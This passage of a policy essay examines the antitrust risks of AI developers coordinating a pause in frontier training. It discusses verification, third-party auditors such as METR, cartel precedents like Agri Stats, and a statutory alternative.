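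Verification increases the companies' legal risk. Deadlines, duties to notify, inspections and penalties make a pause more credible, but they are also evidence that the companies have an agreement. A company that slows down alone and publishes its own figures runs little legal risk, because it has no agreement with other companies.

Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Their complaint rests on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The case may fail because publicly supporting a rival's proposal is much weaker than agreeing to a binding cap, but a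 signed agreement with compute audits would give later plaintiffs much better evidence.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Officials have been skeptical. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doubted the companies' sincerity, and the title of another Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, gives the administration's view of a broader request. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

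Some exchanges of information carry much less antitrust risk than others. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies already share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the antitrust agencies have been relaxed about properly structured sharing of technical information on cyber threats. Agreeing on how to count FLOP looks more like setting a technical standard than restricting output. Privately exchanging future training schedules would be far riskier, because each company could use them to decide how fast it needed to move.

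### Whether a third party can hold the data

Coe and Vaynman point out that a trusted third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security by seeing everything and revealing only whether each side was complying. Each side would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side could not extract secrets from it. The CIA's use of inspectors in Iraq shows that it is reasonable to worry about this. METR would therefore need to protect its computers and staff as carefully as the companies protect theirs.

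An intermediary gives less protection under competition law. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat producers and distributed it among them. The government alleged that the data helped producers raise prices and reduce output, according to the American Action Forum, and the case has since been settled. American agencies once had guidance on such exchanges, written for health care but used more widely, which they withdrew in 2023. It treated an exchange as normally safe if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and each published statistic combined data from at least five companies, none with more than a quarter of the total. A fortnightly table with a line for each AI developer would not have met these conditions, even if METR ran it.

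Reporting only whether each company is keeping its promise would protect trade secrets much better, but it would not remove the legal problem. Members of a cartel also want to know whether the others are keeping to their limits, and a yes or no answer is enough for that. Felstead considers a version in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs tests and triggers pauses. That would be easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

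Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they adopt it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists this as one of several existing tools. Another is a law that protects joint research from triple damages, but it excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. The FTC and the Justice Department have also asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors, including data sharing.

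Legislation would solve the problem more completely. A developer that limits a training run because a statute requires it has not conspired with anyone, and it can send its compute records to a regulator without giving them to a rival. The regulator could use an evaluator such as METR to inspect the records and publish a finding on each company's compliance. Chinese developers would remain outside the system unless their government agreed to something similar. If it did, governments would face the same questions about inspections that they faced with missiles.
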